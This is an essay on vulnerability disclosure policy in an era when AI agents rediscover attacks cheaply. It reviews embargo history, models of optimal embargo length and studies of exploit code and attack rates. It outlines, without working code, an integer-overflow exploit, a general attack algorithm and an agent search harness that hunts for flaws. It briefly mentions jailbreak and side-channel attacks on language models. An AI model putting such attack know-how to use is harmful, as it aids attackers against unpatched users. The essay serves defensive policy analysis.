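# Disclosing attack methods when AI agents can cheaply rediscover them

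## Background: exploits, attack algorithms and the ways to disclose them

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone make it do what it should not. An exploit is working code, or a crafted input, that uses a particular vulnerability. Vulnerability disclosure means telling other people about a vulnerability, and most of the debate is about whom to tell, how much detail to give and how soon. Someone who finds a vulnerability in a program, a cipher or an AI model can tell its maintainers, everyone or nobody. People usually hold details back because attackers may not have them yet.

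That reason has become weaker. AI agents, which are language models that run programs and work through long tasks on their own, now find vulnerabilities quickly and cheaply. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) writes that Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year. Attackers have agents too, and Silvanovich warns that they are now more likely to find the same bugs. What does keeping an attack secret still achieve if anyone with a capable agent can reproduce it?

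The answer depends partly on what the finder keeps secret, because a single discovery yields several things that the finder can publish or withhold separately.

### Six things a finder can disclose

Snapbarn is an invented program that runs the picture galleries of a few thousand small websites. When a visitor uploads a picture, Snapbarn reads the width and height from the start of the file, multiplies them and reserves that many bytes of memory. It stores the product as a 32-bit number, which wraps around to zero after 4,294,967,295. A file that declares a width of 65,536 and a height of 65,537 therefore gets only 65,536 bytes for more than four billion pixels. Snapbarn copies the pixels in anyway and overwrites the memory past the end of the reserved space. An attacker who chooses those pixels carefully can take over the server.

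The finder could disclose:

1. That a flaw exists: "Snapbarn has a serious vulnerability, and its maintainer received a report on 1 March."
2. Where it is: "The size calculation in the upload code can overflow."
3. How to defend: "Until version 4.2 is out, refuse any picture more than 10,000 pixels wide or high."
4. A working exploit: the picture file itself, which gives control of the server to anyone who uploads it.
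5. A general attack algorithm, meaning a procedure that produces attacks against many targets. Here it would take any program that reads pictures, trace each calculation that reserves memory, solve for the dimensions that make it overflow and build a file around them. The Snapbarn exploit is one item of its output.
6. The search harness that found all this: the agent, its instructions, a program that scores each attempt (did the server crash, could the agent read a file planted there?) and a budget of computing time. With other instructions and another scoring program, the same harness could hunt for flaws in login pages.

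Project Zero has tried announcing that a vulnerability exists before releasing its details. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, the team publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date on which the details will come out. Willis argues that this gives attackers almost no help, since everybody already assumes that any moderately complex system has vulnerabilities.

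Defensive advice is harder to separate from the rest. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, argued that administrators don't need to know how a vulnerability works, just as a person with a headache doesn't need to know how to cause one. That is mostly true of administrators, but anyone who reads the advice about oversized pictures also learns roughly where in Snapbarn to look for the vulnerability.

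An attacker can use an exploit without understanding how it works. Schneier (2001) argues in *Full Disclosure* that the danger increases by "orders of magnitude" once somebody writes an automatic tool, because people with no skill can then use it for free. Project Zero (2019) distinguishes proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates one flaw, from a full chain of exploits, which breaks into a device from start to finish. It publishes proof-of-concept code because attackers would still have much work to do.

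Which attackers benefit depends on what is disclosed. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reason that a scientific insight mostly helps skilled people who could not quite have reached it themselves, while code mostly helps less skilled people, since experts can rebuild the code from the paper. By that reasoning, a written description of the Snapbarn algorithm mostly helps experts, and the picture file mostly helps novices. A harness may help both, because the agent supplies much of the skill. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, find that the skill needed to use or build offensive tools has dropped sharply, and cite a case in which attackers used an open-source harness against Thailand's Ministry of Finance.

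### Three positions

Debate about disclosure has long focused on three positions: no disclosure, full disclosure, and coordinated disclosure with a deadline. CERT/CC, a long-standing American clearing house for vulnerability reports, also lists intermediate options in its guide *Disclosure Choices*. These include private disclosure, in which a vendor tells only its own customers, and limited disclosure, in which the public learns enough to protect itself but gets no exploit code.

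Silence sounds like the position of a vendor with something to hide, but it has a serious argument behind it, and Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, worked it out as a decision problem. Suppose you are the first person anywhere to find a flaw in some popular program. If you report it, the vendor releases a fix, attackers learn of the flaw at the same moment, and they break into machines whose owners have not updated. Call the cost of those break-ins $C_{pub}$. If you say nothing, there is some probability $p$ that an attacker finds the flaw independently. That attacker exploits it privately for a while, at a cost $C_{priv}$, until someone notices, and then the public phase follows anyway. Otherwise nobody finds it again and the cost is zero. Reporting lowers the expected cost of break-ins only if

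$$p\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}.$$

If the private phase does a quarter as much damage as the public one, reporting a flaw reduces the expected damage only when $p$, the probability of rediscovery, exceeds 80 per cent. Rescorla's model already favours disclosure, because it assumes that every rediscovery is made by an attacker. If a program has a very large number of flaws, a second person is unlikely to find the same one in any given period.

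The model leaves out any pressure that publication puts on vendors to write better software, an effect for which Rescorla saw no good data. Its conclusion also depends on $p$, which agents can increase. As CERT/CC points out, the policy is hard to check against experience because the flaws that people keep quiet about are by definition missing from the record.

Supporters of full disclosure, who would give all the details to everyone, assume a high $p$. Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, argued that when one person finds a problem, someone else probably has already found it or soon will, and pointed to exploits that surfaced while vendors were still working on the fix. Users who know of a flaw can at least switch the program off. Schneier added an argument about incentives that does not depend on rediscovery. He argued that vendors ignore flaws that nobody can see,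 deny vague reports and call detailed ones theoretical, so only details and demonstration code make them act. His example was Niels Ferguson, a researcher who found a flaw in Intel's video encryption but withheld it for fear of prosecution. Intel then dismissed the break as theoretical, and outsiders could not judge who was right.

Even so, Schneier wanted vendors to have a few weeks' notice, and thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use exploits. His position is close to coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The period of secrecy before publication, called the embargo, gives the maintainer time to fix the flaw, and the deadline presses them to do it. Project Zero's researchers had let vendors set the timing for over a decade, and found that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. With a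 90-day deadline, vendors fixed 95.5 per cent of the reported flaws on time, by the team's count of July 2025. The figure shows that deadlines make vendors act faster, but it is weaker evidence that users are safer overall, because some vendors, as Project Zero concedes, put its reports ahead of others that carry no deadline.

### From mailing lists to the 90-day deadline

Vulnerabilities were at first kept secret. The original CERT, founded in 1988, collected and checked reports, alerted the vendors and published only once a fix existed, so vendors had no deadline. Schneier recalls flaws that stayed unfixed for years and vendors who threatened researchers for wanting to discuss them. Bugtraq, an open mailing list for discussing vulnerabilities in full, started in 1993 in response. Its moderator, Aleph One (1999), advised members in *Administrivia* to give a vendor one or two weeks to respond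 and to post if no reply came, so the list was less reckless than its reputation.

In 2000, CERT announced that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (Hernan, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, 2000). It would still not publish exploit code, according to ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000).

A year later, a series of computer worms appeared, which are programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine. Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed the people who had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting the flaws that the worms used. Some of the worms contained the published code unchanged, down to the file names. This is good evidence that the worm writers copied the code, but it doesn't show whether they could have managed without it. Culp also reported that vendors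 had released the patches beforehand, in some cases a year earlier, and that few people had installed them, which is a rival explanation. Security specialists call the time between the release of a fix and its installation by users the patch gap. Willis also describes an earlier delay, the upstream patch gap, in which, for example, a chip maker has a fix ready but the phone makers who use the chip have not yet built it into their products.

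By 2010, security researchers were again complaining about vendors. In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*, Evans, Grosse and colleagues (2010), all on Google's security team, wrote that companies were using the phrase "responsible disclosure" to delay repairs, sometimes for years, while criminals with the same tools as the researchers found the same flaws. They proposed giving vendors at most 60 days to fix critical flaws in widely deployed software.

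Google's Project Zero, which began work in July 2014, settled on a 90-day disclosure deadline. Critics attacked it for publishing a Microsoft flaw days before the scheduled patch, and in 2015 it added a 14-day grace period. By then, vendors had fixed 85 per cent of its first 154 bugs within 90 days, according to TechRadar's *Defensive Google backs down on security disclosure procedures*. Google extended the deadline to the rest of the company because, it argued, attackers invest far more than defenders in finding vulnerabilities and often already know about serious ones (Google, 2015).

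Ninety days became a common reference point, but CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets 45 days. In 2021 Project Zero began waiting another 30 days after a fix so that users could install it. In November 2026 it dropped that wait and announced a timetable of shorter deadlines.

### Why a general attack algorithm fits badly

All these rules assume a specific flaw, a maintainer who can fix it, and a fix that eliminates the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publishing software vulnerabilities tends to help defenders: somebody can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, it reaches users over the internet, and attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. All of this is true of the Snapbarn exploit, and its picture file will be harmless once every gallery runs version 4.2. But the algorithm that produced the file will still work on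 any other picture program with an unguarded multiplication, including future ones.

The first difficulty is finding someone to notify. *Talking Trojan* (2022) examines the disclosure of Trojan Source, an attack that uses invisible characters to make program code look different to a human reader than to the computer. It affected most compilers, code editors and code repositories at once, so there was no single vendor to tell. *Whisper Leak* (2025) presents a side-channel attack on language models, which infers information from outward signs of a system's activity. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. By October, OpenAI, Mistral AI, xAI and Microsoft had put defences in place. Others declined, several never answered, and the researchers published in November anyway. An embargo of this kind also depends on all 28 companies keeping the secret. Project Zero avoids sharing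 reports with third parties partly because it has seen that doing so raises the risk of leaks.

Researchers who study jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to produce what it was trained to refuse, have drawn opposite conclusions about disclosure from similar difficulties. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that two emails to Anthropic's user-safety address brought no meaningful feedback, and that the researchers then looked for individual employees' addresses and got a reply from one employee. They withheld their findings for the time being, calling such attacks "inherently complex to fix". For *ADVERSA* (2026), the researcher notified no vendor because the methods were already widely known and not specific to any model, but still kept the exact prompts out of the paper.

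Some flaws cannot be fixed with a patch, and Shevlane and Dafoe give a mechanical example. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. This was an attack algorithm because it applied to master-keyed locks in general. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, lock by lock. Locksmiths were furious, but eWeek's *To Tell or Not to Tell* reported that they and criminals had known the method for decades, so secrecy had mainly kept it from the people who relied on the locks.

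The people who wrote the software disclosure rules anticipated some of this. CERT's 2000 policy allowed a different disclosure date when the fix required changing an established standard. Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack on processor design. This is one of the 10 exceptions it lists among about 2,100 cases. Cryptographers face the same problem when the fix is a move to a new cipher. In March 2026, Google went further than a delay and completely withheld the quantum circuits behind a new attack estimate, as Babbush and Neven (2026) explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*.

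Schneier was enthusiastic about publication but made an exception for critical systems that nobody can easily fix. A deadline puts pressure on a vendor who could repair a flaw and has not, but it doesn't help when no repair exists. Publication can still help defenders who can run the algorithm on their own systems and fix the flaws it finds, as the makers of other picture programs could in Snapbarn's case. However, a general algorithm can fail three of the four conditions that Shevlane and Dafoe name, the ones that concern the patch. Agents strengthen the fourth, because they make attackers more likely to discover the algorithm themselves.

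## How withholding reduces harm, and what cheap regeneration changes

Withholding an attack delays attackers only until they find it themselves. How long they take depends on the regeneration cost, which is the money, time, skill and model access needed to reproduce a withheld attack from public information. A small numerical model illustrates the benefit of withholding. Its figures are invented, but much of the published theory on disclosure concerns at least one of its four quantities.

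### An illustrative model

Suppose the last of Snapbarn's galleries will install the repaired version on day $T$. If the finder publishes the malicious picture today, attackers use it from today and do harm $h$ every day until then, or $hT$ in all. If the finder keeps it secret, attackers have to find it themselves. Assume they are as likely to succeed on one day as on any other, and that they need $M$ days on average. The chance that they still lack the attack after $t$ days is then $e^{-t/M}$, which statisticians call an exponential waiting time. Every day without the attack saves $h$, so withholding averts an expected harm of

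$$\int_0^T h\,e^{-t/M}\,dt = h\,M\,(1-e^{-T/M}).$$

With $T$ at 90 days, and counting in days' worth of $h$, the results are:

| Average time to rediscovery ($M$) | Harm averted by withholding | Harm that happens anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 89 days | 1 day |
| 30 days | 28.5 days | 61.5 days |
| One day | 1 day | 89 days |

Rediscovery can become much faster before withholding loses much of its benefit. If $M$ falls from ten years to four, withholding still prevents 87 days of harm, but if $M$ falls from 30 days to one, nearly all the remaining benefit disappears.

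### How long to wait

In this version secrecy never does any damage, so the finder might as well keep quiet until day 90 whatever $M$ is. But secrecy also has a cost. Gallery owners who knew about the flaw could refuse oversized pictures or switch off uploads. Call the cost of keeping them uninformed $d$ per day. Another day of secrecy is worth having only while $h\,e^{-t/M}$ exceeds $d$, so the best day to publish is

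$$t^* = M \ln(h/d),$$

or day $T$, if that comes sooner. Let $h$ be ten times $d$. For an $M$ of 30 days the best embargo lasts 69 days, and for an $M$ of one day it lasts 2.3 days.

Keeping the old 90-day embargo when $M$ is one day would avert one day's harm from the attack, but keeping users uninformed would do them the equivalent of nine days' harm. At this ratio of $h$ to $d$, a 90-day embargo is worse than immediate publication whenever $M$ is below about nine days. Immediate publication is not the best choice either, because the first 2.3 days of secrecy avert 0.9 days' harm and cause only 0.23. Easy regeneration shortens the best embargo in proportion to $M$, but the embargo reaches zero only if ignorance harms defenders as much as the attack does.

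Not knowing about a flaw arguably does users no harm until an attacker has it. If $d$ applies only from that moment, the formula becomes $M\ln(1+h/d)$ and the two embargoes become 72 and 2.4 days, close to the earlier results.

Because of the logarithm, the best embargo depends much less on harm than on the speed of rediscovery. Making the attack a hundred times more harmful relative to $d$ only triples the best embargo, while making rediscovery a hundred times faster divides it by a hundred. A more severe flaw also usually raises $d$ along with $h$, since users have more to gain from a warning, so the ratio may not change at all. This supports the decision in Project Zero's new policy to set the same deadline for every flaw it reports. Silvanovich argues that severity changes the effect on users but not the likelihood that attackers will discover the flaw.

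Silvanovich uses the same reasoning to argue for shorter deadlines, saying that delay helps less now because attackers are more likely to find the flaw during the embargo, but that it still helps in the short term. Project Zero's deadline is now 90 days, and it will fall to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. If $h$ is ten times $d$, those would be the best embargoes for an $M$ of about 39, 26 and 13 days, respectively. Project Zero chose the deadlines to set a pace that vendors would find difficult but realistic, not through this calculation.

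### One attacker or all of them

The simple model treats attackers as a single person who does the same damage whether the attack came from a publication or from private work. That is its least realistic assumption. Rescorla separates private from public exploitation because someone who finds a flaw alone, and perhaps tells a few friends, will normally do less damage than everyone who reads about it. Say this small group does harm at a rate $g$, lower than $h$. Withholding until day $T$ then averts

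$$(h-g)\,T + g\,M\,(1-e^{-T/M}).$$

If $g$ is a quarter of $h$ and $M$ is one day, secrecy prevents about 68 of the 90 days' harm, compared with one day's harm in the simple version. So most of the benefit of secrecy remains even if one attacker rediscovers the attack overnight. The benefit disappears when many attackers rediscover it, or when the one who has it passes it on.

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term counterfactual possession for the possibility that an attacker would acquire the knowledge even without the publication. Attackers may discover it independently, and sharing spreads each discovery to other attackers. If thirty attackers search independently and each needs 30 days on average, the first succeeds after one day on average. If that attacker sells the exploit widely, the others have it too, and the relevant $M$ is one day.

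If attackers don't share, an average over all of them is misleading. In a 2004 mailing-list exchange with Rescorla, Arnold Reinhold objected that the argument against finding flaws treated attackers as "a monolithic group". He divided them into ego hackers, petty criminals and high-threat attackers such as hostile governments, who were probably stockpiling flaws. Suppose half of the potential harm comes from attackers who need a day and half from attackers who need ten years. Withholding for 90 days averts 45 days' harm, but using the average $M$, about five years, would give an estimate of 88. The slow half is still a reason not to publish early, because even after the first week, when the fast attackers almost certainly have the exploit, each further day of secrecy averts half of $h$, which is five times $d$ in the earlier example.

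Shevlane and Dafoe say publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. They warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers, who may need no help. Agents change who is in this zone. More people can now discover an attack for themselves, so publication helps them less. But agents also help people who could never have turned a written description into a working exploit, and those people now gain more from publication than they used to.

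### What makes rediscovery fast

Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) tries to explain how the computer security maxim "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" could both be right. Secrecy works well against a first attack but badly if attackers can probe the defences repeatedly with little effort and learn from each attempt, as they can with firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlights Swire's variable $L$, which is how much an attacker learns from each attack. In the terms used here, $M$ falls when attempts take less effort and also when $L$ rises. A search harness has both effects, because the agent makes many attempts and the scoring program measures how close each one came.

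Swire sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |

Publishing a map of a minefield belongs in the military box, since the army that laid the mines has little to learn from outsiders. As $M$ falls, a disclosure moves from the top row to the bottom one, because attackers would soon have had the information anyway. How much publication then helps depends on the column, which agents also affect. Defenders who can use agents to find the flaw themselves need the finder's warning less, so $d$ falls too. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore ask whether attackers and defenders would each have had the information without publication.

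An embargo rarely keeps everything secret, and any leak lowers $M$. If an advisory on the first day reveals where to look and cuts attackers' average search from ten years to 30 days, the harm averted drops from 89 days to 28.5. The fix also reveals information about the flaw. Suppose it ships on day 60, users finish installing it on day 90, and attackers can work out the flaw from it immediately, an assumption Silvanovich calls reasonable though imperfect. Secrecy then protects nobody during the last 30 days, and even with an $M$ of ten years it averts only about 60 days' harm.

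Attackers may already know about the flaw. If the probability of that is $q$, withholding averts only $1-q$ times as much harm, and the best embargo becomes $M\ln((1-q)h/d)$. If $q = 1/2$, the 69-day embargo shortens to 48 days.

It is harder to decide whose discoveries should count. Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this aside and ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Suppose attackers would take 100 days on average to rediscover a method, and rival researchers would take ten to publish it. If both groups count, $M$ is about nine days, and a 90-day embargo averts about nine days' harm. If only the attackers count, it averts 59 days' harm.

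Their rule makes sense for a small field whose members can agree on a norm, because otherwise each group excuses its own carelessness by expecting it from the others. The rule is less persuasive when anyone with a subscription to a capable agent might find and post the result. The finder's restraint has little influence on those people, and when the decision is about a single flaw, their likely publication limits secrecy just as the attackers' own work does.

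### Repair time

The model holds $T$ fixed, but vendors work faster under pressure. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) centres on this effect. In that paper, a coordinator decides how long to withhold publication, and the vendor decides when to release the patch knowing that deadline. Without a deadline, the vendor takes longer than is good for users. The best deadline therefore gives the vendor enough time to write a patch while still making it hurry.

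This argument holds even when rediscovery is slow, but it matters more when rediscovery is fast. Suppose a shorter deadline gets every user protected by day 45 instead of day 90, and the flaw stays secret until then. When $M$ is ten years, the shorter deadline prevents less than one day of expected harm, because there was little to prevent. When $M$ is 30 days, expected harm falls from 61.5 days to about 22, and when $M$ is one day, it falls from 89 to 44. With $M$ that short, secrecy prevents little harm, so nearly all the improvement has to come from faster repair.

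Some attacks have no fix, so $T$ is infinite and the harm averted is $hM$. If $M$ is ten years, that is 3,650 days' harm, about forty times as much as for a flaw that users can repair in 90 days. If $M$ is one day, withholding averts one day's harm in both cases. The case for withholding an unfixable attack therefore depends far more on slow rediscovery than the case for an ordinary embargo does. It also depends on whether defenders can use the knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker. In that case $d$ is close to zero, and the formula for $t^*$ gives no publication date. For a general attack algorithm that other maintainers could run on their own programs, $d$ is higher.

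### Never reporting the flaw

Rescorla's case for telling nobody about a flaw, not even the vendor, relied on rediscovery being improbable. Rescorla also argued that withholding has some value even when somebody is bound to find the flaw eventually, because people prefer a future cost to the same cost today. A curve fitted to vulnerabilities found between 1997 and 2002 gave an average wait of 48.6 months before discovery. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a cost that arrives after that wait is equivalent to 89 per cent of the same cost now. Reporting the flaw is then worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker would lead to costs at least 12 per cent higher than discovery by an honest researcher. Rescorla doubted that it would, because widespread break-ins would soon alert administrators.

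If the average wait in the same calculation is 30 days, the later cost is worth 99.75 per cent of the present one. Reporting is then the better choice if private exploitation would add more than a quarter of one per cent to the damage. So Rescorla's own method supports telling the vendor about flaws that agents will soon find.

The original estimate was uncertain because the data could not exclude a rediscovery rate close to zero. The calculation also assumed that people find flaws in random order. Rescorla recognised that if searchers tended to find flaws in the same order, someone else would soon find any flaw that the first finder kept secret. Agents built on the same model might well search this way, but we would need measurements to know how often they do.

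Attackers also choose whether to search at all, which the exponential model does not account for. Canann (2019), in *Essays in Applied and Computational Game Theory*, gives a profit-seeking attacker three options: pay to search for an unknown flaw, exploit the flaw that the latest update reveals on machines whose owners have not installed it, or give up. Disclosure here means releasing an update, and silence means leaving the flaw unfixed. If searching costs more than it is likely to earn, silence is always better, because the attacker gives up, whereas an update would reveal a flaw they could exploit without paying to search. Disclosure can be better only when the attacker would search anyway and enough users install updates.

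For a middle range of search costs, Canann derives an exact condition. Let $\theta_i$ be the weight of user $i$, $v$ the value of the software and $D$ the damage from an attack, each per unit of weight. Updating costs each user $c_u$, $\xi$ users update, and a search succeeds with probability $\delta$. Disclosure is better if

$$\sum_{\text{not updating}} \theta_i + \xi\,\frac{c_u}{v+D} < \delta \sum_{\text{all}} \theta_i.$$

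The left side is the loss from disclosure, through exposed users and the trouble of updating. The right side is the loss from unknown flaws under silence. One of Canann's examples has three users with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, a $v$ of 2, and $D$ and $c_u$ both equal to 1. The user with the least at stake doesn't update. The left side comes to 0.92 and the weights add up to 1.5, so for a search cost in the middle range, disclosure wins if $\delta$ exceeds 61 per cent. The example sets $\delta$ at 50 per cent, which is below that threshold.

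Canann believed that searching for unknown flaws was taking more resources, citing reports from the security company Symantec that attackers were turning away from them, and concluded that policy should move towards withholding flaws. Agents have since reduced the resources needed for search, and under those conditions the same model can support disclosure. Its condition about updating still applies: if most users ignore the patch, releasing it mainly helps the attacker.

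### Giving defenders the better model first

When agents do the searching, whoever controls access to them can influence $M$ directly. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is weakening all three conditions for a disclosure window to work: attackers don't already know the flaw, patching is faster than independent rediscovery, and turning a released patch into an exploit takes long enough for users to update. They ask whether an AI company could restore the defenders' head start through the way it releases a new model.

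Their game has a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory can release the new model to both sides at once, withhold it from both, or give it to the defender some weeks early. The attacker has to detect a flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a patch. The defender has to detect the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. In each week-long round, each side can attempt one step, with a probability of success that depends on its model. If the chance of completing a step in a given round is $\kappa$, the step takes $1/\kappa$ weeks on average.

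When attackers and defenders get each new model at the same time, moving from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview makes attacks about a quarter more frequent but barely changes the defender's losses. Giving Mythos Preview only to the defender, with the attacker one generation behind, reduces those losses by 28 per cent. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from being more capable than attackers and gain little when both sides improve equally.

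They attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender having more tasks, but their estimates suggest this is only part of the explanation. The average times for a single flaw add up to about 39 weeks for an attacker using GPT-4o to get a working exploit and about 35 weeks for a defender to ship a patch. With Mythos Preview, the attacker needs seven weeks and the defender ten. So the defender used to ship first, though not early enough for every user to install the patch in time. The defender lost that lead as the models became better at writing exploits.

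In Landolt and colleagues' main case, the best head start is 24 weeks, but it falls to 12 if there is one flaw to fix instead of two. The result also depends on success rates that GPT-5.1 estimated from benchmark results while playing five kinds of security expert, and on a cost of delaying a release that Landolt and colleagues chose themselves because no public data exist. The finding that some head start is better than none is more robust, as it held in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations that varied the success rates. In all the simulations, the attacker has to wait for this one laboratory. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work, but a rival that released an equally capable model during those 24 weeks would end the head start early.

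## What published exploit code did to attack rates

Withholding an exploit prevents harm only if publishing it would have led to more attacks. Researchers have tried to measure that increase since the early 2000s, mostly by matching records of attacks with the dates when flaws, patches and exploit code became public. They broadly agree that publication makes attacks happen sooner. The evidence is less clear on how much publication adds to the total number of attacks, and on how much of the effect comes from the code rather than the announcement of the flaw.

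Serious flaws in popular software attract both published code and attacks, which is the main difficulty in measuring the code's effect. Suppose publishing code had no effect. Of 100 flaws in popular programs, half get public exploit code, and attackers use 20 per cent whether or not there is code. Of 900 flaws in obscure programs, 5 per cent get code, and attackers use 1 per cent, again whether or not there is code. Anyone who pooled the thousand flaws would find attacks on 11 per cent of those with code and 2 per cent of those without, and might conclude that code makes an attack five times as likely. Attacks can also lead to published code, because people write and share exploit code for flaws that attackers are already using.

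Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute (2021), in *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, examined almost 60,000 flaws that entered the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, from 2017 to 2020. Public exploit code existed for 6.5 per cent of them, 3.7 per cent had confirmed attacks, and 1.3 per cent had both. Attackers therefore used 20 per cent of the flaws with public code and under 3 per cent of the rest, a ratio of about eight to one. About two thirds of the flaws that attackers used had no known public code.

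Severity may explain less of that ratio than one would expect. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found that the type of flaw helped a great deal in predicting whether somebody would publish an exploit, but a higher severity score raised the likelihood only slightly. Severity scores don't measure how many people use a program, though, so popularity could still explain much of the ratio.

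### The same flaw before and after disclosure

Comparing attacks on the same flaw before and after disclosure avoids part of this problem, because the program is about as popular the week after as the week before. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, made this comparison for zero-day attacks, which exploit undisclosed flaws. Symantec had kept records of files that users downloaded on 11 million computers, including files that nobody knew to be malicious at the time. Bilge and Dumitras searched these records for files that antivirus software later linked to particular Windows flaws. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average.

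Most of these private attacks were small. For half of the flaws, the malicious files had reached a dozen computers or fewer before disclosure, although three flaws were used against thousands of machines or more. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. These findings support Rescorla's assumption that an attacker who keeps a flaw private usually does much less damage than the many attackers who exploit it after disclosure.

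The largest factors are probably too high. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, which are different events. Their search also missed many exploits that change form with each copy or hide in documents, so the early counts are too low. The study also can't separate the effect of exploit code from that of disclosure, because public databases gave a release date for an exploit in only four of the 18 cases, and each time it was within a day of the disclosure.

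Attackers also react to disclosures they expect, so an approaching deadline can cause some attacks before anything is published. Bilge and Dumitras mention that somebody sent the exploit used against the security company RSA in 2011 to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to get as much use out of it as possible.

Without a comparison group, a general rise in attacks could look like an effect of disclosure, at least at the low end of that range. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) included one in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* They used traffic from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so almost anything they receive is suspicious. In nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, the researchers counted attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws.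 Some of the flaws were still secret during the recording, and the researchers identified attacks on those afterwards. They then compared the change in attacks on published flaws with the change in attacks on secret ones over the same interval. By this measure, disclosure added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48.

These two estimates appear to result from a sign error. In the paper's table, published flaws without a patch received an average of 2.24 attacks a day in the third period and 0.28 in the fourth. The table lists this fall of 1.96 as a rise, and the averages include this error. Correcting the sign reduces the estimated effect of disclosure to about 0.25 attacks a day, less than the standard error the paper reports for it, and almost eliminates the estimated effect of patching.

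The paper's regressions do not use that entry. In one that controls for the fixed characteristics of each flaw, disclosure adds an estimated 0.11 attacks a day and a patch adds another 0.17. In another that also controls for the time since publication, a patch for a known flaw removes about 31 attacks a day, which is hard to believe when the average published, unpatched flaw received 0.45. Only 44 of the 328 flaws received any attacks, so a few heavily attacked ones strongly influence every estimate. Disclosure increases attacks under every method, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

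Arora and colleagues found no significant effect of public exploit code on attacks. This is weak evidence that the code is harmless, because the regression had a separate term for nearly every attacked flaw, which left almost no variation in attacks for the code variable to explain. A simpler comparison of delays is more informative. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but only 16 days after one was published with a patch. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers learned from the patches, which agents can now do for them.

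### Full against limited disclosure

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares full disclosure with coordinated disclosure, which it calls limited disclosure, rather than with secrecy. All the software flaws it covers eventually become public, so differences between known and unknown flaws don't affect the comparison. It uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, recorded in 2006 and 2007 according to Bhattacharya's summary of the paper.

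Attacks on fully disclosed flaws began sooner, spread faster and reached more firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same because they also ended sooner. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, an earlier analysis by Ransbotham and Mitra, found a slight fall in the total. The two researchers explain in LSE Business Review that attackers abandon a flaw when it stops working, so an earlier end suggests that defenders deployed countermeasures earlier. They do not conclude that limited disclosure is better.

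The same number of attacks can do different amounts of harm. The alerts record attempts, and an attempt made before any countermeasure exists is more likely to succeed than one made a year later. More firms also came under attack. On the other hand, finders may choose full disclosure when a vendor ignores them or when attacks have already begun, so the faster attacks may partly be a cause of the disclosure. Mitra and Ransbotham had detailed data on each vulnerability's characteristics, but not on why the finder chose to publish.

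They also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many vulnerabilities. They attribute this to attackers taking advantage of periods when security staff are overstretched. If so, immediate publication may be more dangerous in 2026 than it was in 2007, because AI-assisted searches are adding to the number of flaws staff have to handle.

### Exploit code before the patch

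When people publish exploit code, they usually do it quickly. Householder and colleagues found public exploits for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws over six years. The median delay was two days, although a minority of late exploits raised the mean to 91 days. Defenders therefore often have little time between hearing of a flaw and facing attackers who have code for it.

Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with flaws whose patch came first. They combined repair records from nearly 500 organisations with attack data from several sources, including the security company Fortinet. When the code came first, attacks came 98 days earlier on average, with a median of 90 days. Their previous report, summarised in Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?*, used 473 flaws from 2019 and put the difference at 47 days.

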